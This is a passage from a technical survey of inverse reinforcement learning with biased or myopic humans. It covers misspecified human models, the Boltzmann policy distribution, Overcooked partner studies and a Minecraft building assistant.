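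In the third setting, a simulated driver moves into a lane that contains two slower cars. The driver gives one of four possible weights to keeping a target speed, so the machine again starts with 1.39 nats of uncertainty.

| Planning horizon | Information gained (nats) | Similarity of inferred to true reward | Score when driving by the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
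| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

At horizons of 3 and 5 steps, drivers who care enough about speed leave the road to overtake, and the rest merge between the two cars. At a horizon of 7, all the drivers merge. The information gained matches this pattern almost exactly, since splitting four reward functions evenly between two behaviours gives 0.693 nats and splitting them one against three gives 0.562. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so even the driver with the longest horizon plans less than a second ahead, and the experiment compares drivers who are all short-sighted to different degrees.

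The last two columns come from a more practical method, which returns a single best estimate of the reward. Chan and colleagues started its search at the true reward to keep it from getting stuck on a poor answer, so these figures overstate how well it works. The last column shows that a car can drive well even with a poor estimate. At a horizon of 7 the estimate barely resembles the true reward, but a car that follows it still scores 0.856, where 1 is optimal and 0 is driving straight ahead at constant speed.

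Even when the bias is known, behaviour can reveal too little about a person's rewards to identify the best policy. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this is generally true of hyperbolic discounters. Chan and colleagues' machine had an easier task because it chose from a short list of reward functions.

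### The cost of the wrong model

Chan and colleagues then made the machine assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, whatever bias the person really had. This raised the log loss far more than switching from one correctly modelled bias to another, and the loss could end up higher than before the machine had seen anything. With 64 equally likely reward functions, the log loss starts at 4.16. If the machine becomes confident in the wrong function and lowers the true one's probability to 1 in 1,000, the log loss rises to 6.9.

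On the icy grid, a myopic person who plans up to four steps ahead walks to the reward at the bottom without ever considering the one at the top. A Boltzmann-rational person would take that path only if the top reward were not much larger, so the machine, which assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, infers that it isn't.

In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. A rational person would start on the first day or never. Under a model that assumes noisy optimality, the probability that Alice doesn't care about the paper therefore rises with each idle day and is very high after six. When she finishes the paper, the model treats her behavior as noise, and the probability returns to roughly its original value. Under a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, the probability that she doesn't care never becomes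 high.

An approximate model of the bias can prevent much of this damage. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, a machine that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A machine that confused the two kinds of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, also did better than one that ignored myopia. But they acknowledge that a machine needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. They also suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which would at least make the bias known.

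### How accurate must the model be?

No model of a person will be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, which is 0 when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model gives lower probability to the actions the person actually takes.

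Hong and colleagues first prove that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. If actions are continuous, then for any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. Suppose the machine sees someone pick the point 1 on a line from 0 to 1, and infers that they prefer high numbers. This person actually prefers low numbers, but has an enormous weakness for points extremely close to 1. The interval is so narrow that the weakness barely changes the person's policy as a whole, but it completely changes what the observed choice means. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions the machine happens to observe.

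Their second theorem rules these cases out with an extra condition, and gives a bound:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

Here θ̃ is the inferred reward, θ* is the true one, and the divergence is an average over the states the person visits. The condition, *strong log-concavity*, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards everywhere, by at least c, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three grid where the condition fails, because going up is best when a reward is low or high but not in between.

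The bound can be loose even when the condition holds. In the earlier example with two actions, c is only about 0.018 because the percentages hardly change once θ is large. A divergence of 0.01 nats then allows an error of about 1, enough to confuse θ = 3 with θ = 4. For myopia, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence by a multiple of the error in the discount factor. In their gridworlds, mistaking a discount factor of 0.97 for 0.98 gives a bound of hundreds of nats, which rules out almost nothing.

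Their experiments are more encouraging. On three gridworlds and in the game Lunar Lander, they simulated people who were myopic, misjudged how their actions worked or were still learning, and small divergences went with small errors in the reward. They also collected Lunar Lander landings from ten real people. The unknown reward was the position of the landing pad, so here the experimenters knew what the players wanted. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained one policy to imitate all ten players, then tested a series of models ranging from a near-optimal player to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error. The test was favourable because each model was a blend that moved steadily towards the right answer and the reward was a single number.

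These results are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues, because the two groups mostly studied errors of different sizes. Treating a very myopic person as Boltzmann-rational is a large error, so a bound that grows with the error in the human model allows a large mistake in the inferred reward. Misjudging the strength of the myopia is usually a smaller error, and Chan and colleagues also found that inference often still worked in that case. They also used log loss, which penalises a machine for being confident and wrong, while Hong and colleagues measure only how far its best guess is from the truth.

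The weakest point in the reassuring result is its assumption that exactly one reward function fits the person's behaviour best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this is false in most real cases. They also object to comparing reward functions by squared distance, because doubling every reward changes the distance but not the preferences. A very small reward function and its negative are also close together by this measure, even though they rank all plans in opposite orders.

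Using a better measure of the distance between rewards, and without restricting the possible rewards, Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can produce a very large error in the reward. This happens because the reward could include, for every state, a number that the person gains on entering and loses on leaving. These numbers cancel out only if the machine discounts exactly as the person does. If the discount factor is off by 0.001 and a state's number is 10,000, a spurious reward of 10 remains. This ambiguity could not arise in Hong and colleagues' experiments, which had one unknown number each. Restricting the possible rewards may therefore matter as much as improving the model of the person, although Skalse and Abate warn that the restriction must not exclude the true reward.

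### Adjusting the rationality level

Skalse and Abate also note that a wrong β is harmless when the machine is given the whole policy, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. When the machine has only a few choices to learn from, β matters more because it determines how strongly each one affects the inferred rewards. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fitted β separately to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, using tasks with known rewards.

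Chan, Critch and Dragan found that setting β too high is worse than setting it too low. If someone picks an option worth 2 less than the best one, the model gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−2β) under the true reward function. This is 14% at β = 1 but 0.005% at β = 5, so a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward function. In simulations, a fitted β worked better than a default of 1 for myopic people but not for optimists, and it often did much worse than a correct model of the bias. In a study with seven volunteers, fitting β helped when they demonstrated routes using slippery controls. It made little difference when they compared routes, which they did almost perfectly.

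Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β from one human choice to the next. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A second language model estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and the higher the estimate, the lower they set β.

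Horter and colleagues simulated ratings that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A small language model trained with the varying β gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and about 2% after training with a fixed β. A fixed β can't correct these ratings because it changes how much weight they carry in the reward model, but not which answer most of them favour.

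Chan and colleagues tried to extract information from biased choices, whereas this method mostly discounts them. The method works only if the second model can recognise the bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that model identified more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four it identified less than 55% of the time.

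## Predicting people who err consistently: the Boltzmann policy distribution, 2022

When a machine already knows what a person wants, Boltzmann rationality gives it no way to learn from the person's mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate this with a commuter who can walk to work by any of three routes. Route B is the best, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. Most observers would expect route A again on the fifth day. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B with high confidence, because its forecast depends only on the routes' rewards, which haven't changed.

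Laidlaw and Dragan, both at Berkeley, kept the idea that people tend towards good choices, but in their model a person picks a whole policy and then sticks to it.

### Trajectories and policies

A *trajectory* τ is a sequence of states and actions, such as one walk to work. Boltzmann rationality makes the probability of a trajectory proportional (∝) to the exponential of the reward it earns:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β · Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ)), with the sum running over all time steps t

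The *Boltzmann policy distribution* does the same for policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

Here J(π) is the policy's expected return, the total discounted reward that it earns on average.

The first formula describes someone who follows a single, partly random policy and makes a fresh draw at every step. Once the machine knows the current state, earlier actions tell it nothing more about the next one. Under the second formula, the machine doesn't know which policy the person has, so each action is evidence about it. To predict the next action, the machine averages over policies, giving more weight to those that fit what it has seen:

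P(aₜ | history) = ∫ π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(π | history) dπ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the commuter has one of two policies. The first takes route A 90% of the time and route B otherwise, and the second does the reverse. Their prior probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The predicted probability of A on the first day is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. It rises to 65% after one day of A, 86% after two, and about 90% after four. A model that treats the days as independent also starts at 26% but stays there. That model gives four days of A in a row a probability of 0.5%, compared with 13% for the model that allows for a habit.

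Both formulas still assume that people are usually close to optimal. Someone who plays very badly would surprise either model.

### Computing the distribution

The commuter example has two policies, but a realistic task has infinitely many, each assigning probabilities to actions in every state. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers, z, and returns a probability for each action. Each z gives a different policy, so drawing z once and holding it fixed for an episode simulates one consistent person.

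The network must produce policies that earn a high return but also differ from one another. If it trained on return alone, it could ignore z and always output the best policy it had found. The training objective therefore adds the entropy of the distribution, which measures how varied the policies are. Entropy is very hard to calculate for objects as complicated as policies, so a second network, the *discriminator*, helps estimate it. The discriminator learns to give high scores to policies from the first network and low scores to random policies from a base distribution. Its average score on the first network's policies then approximates the KL divergence between the two distributions. The first network is trained to maximise β · J(π) minus this score, so it learns to produce policies that earn reward but are hard to tell apart from random ones.

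The base distribution also determines how consistent the simulated people are. It draws the action probabilities in each state from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities) with parameter α. A small α makes most policies nearly deterministic, and a large α makes their actions almost random. With six actions and no influence from rewards, seeing someone take an action once raises the predicted probability of that action in the same state from 17% to 55% if α is 0.2, but only to 29% if α is 1. Laidlaw and Dragan used 0.2. The reward term also links states, so an action in one state can change the prediction in another.

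Laidlaw and Dragan tried two ways of predicting a person's next action. The first, *variational inference*, estimates which values of z fit the person's behaviour so far, using a separate bell curve for each number in z. This is slow, and it cannot represent a belief that the person has one of two very different policies. The second doesn't estimate z. They drew 50,000 policies, simulated an episode with each, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next action from everything before it.

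### Predicting players in a kitchen

The first test used simulated people who carried apples from a tree to a basket, walking around an obstacle each way. Some always passed it on the same side, and others chose a side at random each time. The new model predicted all of them better than Boltzmann rationality did, and its advantage was largest for the most consistent. It was better even for the random ones because they never turned back halfway, while Boltzmann rationality kept assigning some probability to their doing so.

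The main test used recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soup. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019) introduced this version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to study how well AI partners work with people. Laidlaw and Dragan used three kitchen layouts and episodes of about three minutes. They compared their model with a near-optimal player, Boltzmann rationality, and *behaviour cloning*, a simple form of imitation learning that trains a network on recordings to predict what people do in each state.

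Boltzmann rationality and the near-optimal player predicted no better than chance in any of the three kitchens. The Boltzmann policy distribution trained on no human data, but with the transformer it predicted almost as well as behaviour cloning. It did worse with variational inference. The prior over policies also mattered, since a cloning network that started from random settings and learned only during the episode generally did worse than the Boltzmann policy distribution.

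The comparison with chance makes Boltzmann rationality look worse than it is. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model can score well by predicting "stay" almost every time. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, Boltzmann rationality predicted better, though still not as well as the other two models. The Boltzmann policy distribution's probabilities were then about as good as those of behaviour cloning, but the action it rated most likely was right slightly less often. They also tried drawing policies from the base distribution without using the reward. This version seemed to predict about as well as those two models until they removed the "stay" actions, after which it predicted poorly. Knowing the reward therefore helped, though the size of the benefit isn't clear from the overall scores.

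*Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) found the same problem with imitation learning. Its cloning network had to play in many different kitchens, and it scored well on prediction mainly by predicting that people would wait, which they do about 55% of the time. When paired with a copy of itself, it never delivered a soup. Yang and colleagues then initialized the network with the parameters of a near-optimal player and trained it on the same data, which came from a simulated person. This network delivered soup, but its prediction score barely changed.

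### Working with a partner

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained AI partners to cook alongside each model of a person. Partners trained with the Boltzmann policy distribution scored higher in all three kitchens than those trained with Boltzmann rationality. Their scores approached those of partners trained with a behaviour-cloning model, which requires human data.

The "human" in this test was a behaviour-cloning network trained on recordings that the other models had not used. Carroll and colleagues had found that results with such a stand-in carried over to real people, "though less strongly". Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* that these stand-ins reproduce only a narrow range of human play.

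Giving the partner a memory of the person's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising for a model built around learning from those actions. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be hard to train. Another possible reason is that the stand-in, a single network trained on many players' recordings, probably has weaker habits than any one player.

Results from later experiments with real players differ on how much human data a partner needs. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, also represent each person by a list of numbers, but learn the numbers' meaning from recorded play. They tested nine partners with 80 people. In the harder of two kitchens, a partner trained with a behaviour-cloning model beat partners from three established methods that used only simulated players. Liang and colleagues' own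 method did best in both kitchens when it combined simulated play with a little human data.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI partner without human data by varying both the simulated partners it played with and the kitchens. It scored the highest of six AI partners in tests with 73 people, but none of the other five had learned from human data either.

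### When the reward is unknown

In all of Laidlaw and Dragan's tests, the machine was given the reward. They point out that their model can also infer rewards from behaviour, and they expect it to do this better than Boltzmann rationality because it predicts people better, but they left this to future work. Shah and colleagues found, however, that predicting people better does not guarantee inferring their rewards better.

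The commuter example shows how the reversed model might help. Suppose the machine starts with equal odds that the commuter wants the shortest walk or enjoys route A. If the commuter enjoys A, the earlier prior probabilities are swapped, so the policy that usually takes A has probability 0.8. After four days of A, a model that treats the days as independent gives odds of 66 to 1 that the commuter enjoys it. The distribution over policies gives odds of only 4 to 1, and further days of A never raise them above that, because a single habit could explain every day. These lower odds could prevent some of the confident errors that Chan and colleagues found so harmful. However, watching the commuter for longer would not reveal whether they take A out of habit or because they enjoy it.

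Yu and colleagues prove a related result for two-player games. Any fixed way of playing is a best response to the partner under some hidden reward function. They apply this by training an AI partner with simulated cooks who pursue randomly chosen rewards, such as one for handling tomatoes. In one kitchen where onion soup is more efficient, they paired this AI with a scripted cook who only put tomatoes in the pot. The pair scored 278, while pairs using three other methods scored between 16 and 23.

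This partner doesn't need to distinguish a cook who likes tomatoes from one who is just used to them. A machine that gives advice has to separate preference from habit, because a commuter who takes route A out of habit might welcome a reminder that route B is shorter, while one who enjoys route A would not.

No published work appears to have used the Boltzmann policy distribution to infer rewards from behavior. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024), a paper for a Berkeley course that Laidlaw and Dragan taught, sketches an alternative in which β varies from state to state. Lerner proposes inferring one shared reward from several people who are each unreliable in different situations, because data from one person could not separate the reward from the unreliability. The method recovered the settings of simulated agents in a small gridworld, but Lerner did not run the planned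 comparison with Laidlaw and Dragan's model.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead assumes an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best policy, and finds every reward function consistent with that limit. For the commuter, these would include some that favour route A and some under which A is slightly worse than B.

### Inferring goals in Minecraft

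Laidlaw returned to unknown rewards with a larger group at Berkeley. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) developed an assistant that helps someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, but the assistant trains on houses that people designed, so it can learn which plans are plausible. During training, it practises with a model of a person who knows the plan. It learns to predict the plan and the person's next action, and uses those predictions to search ahead.

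To choose the model of the person, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight candidates with real builders. Two pursued the reward alone, one of them an approximation of Boltzmann rationality. Three used behaviour cloning, trained on up to 18 recorded sessions with five people. The other three used piKL, a method that searches for rewarding actions but favours those that are likely under the cloning model. The table gives the prediction error of the two reward-based models and of the behaviour-cloning and piKL models trained on all the recordings.

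| Model of the person | Prediction error (cross-entropy), people building alone | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Boltzmann rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planning for reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-based models built too fast and predicted people badly, while behaviour cloning predicted them well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. Only piKL came close to people in both its predictions and its building speed. Assistants trained with piKL models also worked best across the eight simulated builders, and those trained with the reward-based models worked worst. Laidlaw and colleagues did not include the Boltzmann policy distribution in the comparison, but they found support for its central idea, that a person's past actions help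 to predict the next one. Removing the cloning network's memory raised its error from 1.89 to 2.13.

Sixteen people then built houses with the assistant that had trained with piKL. They needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an experienced human player. The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.
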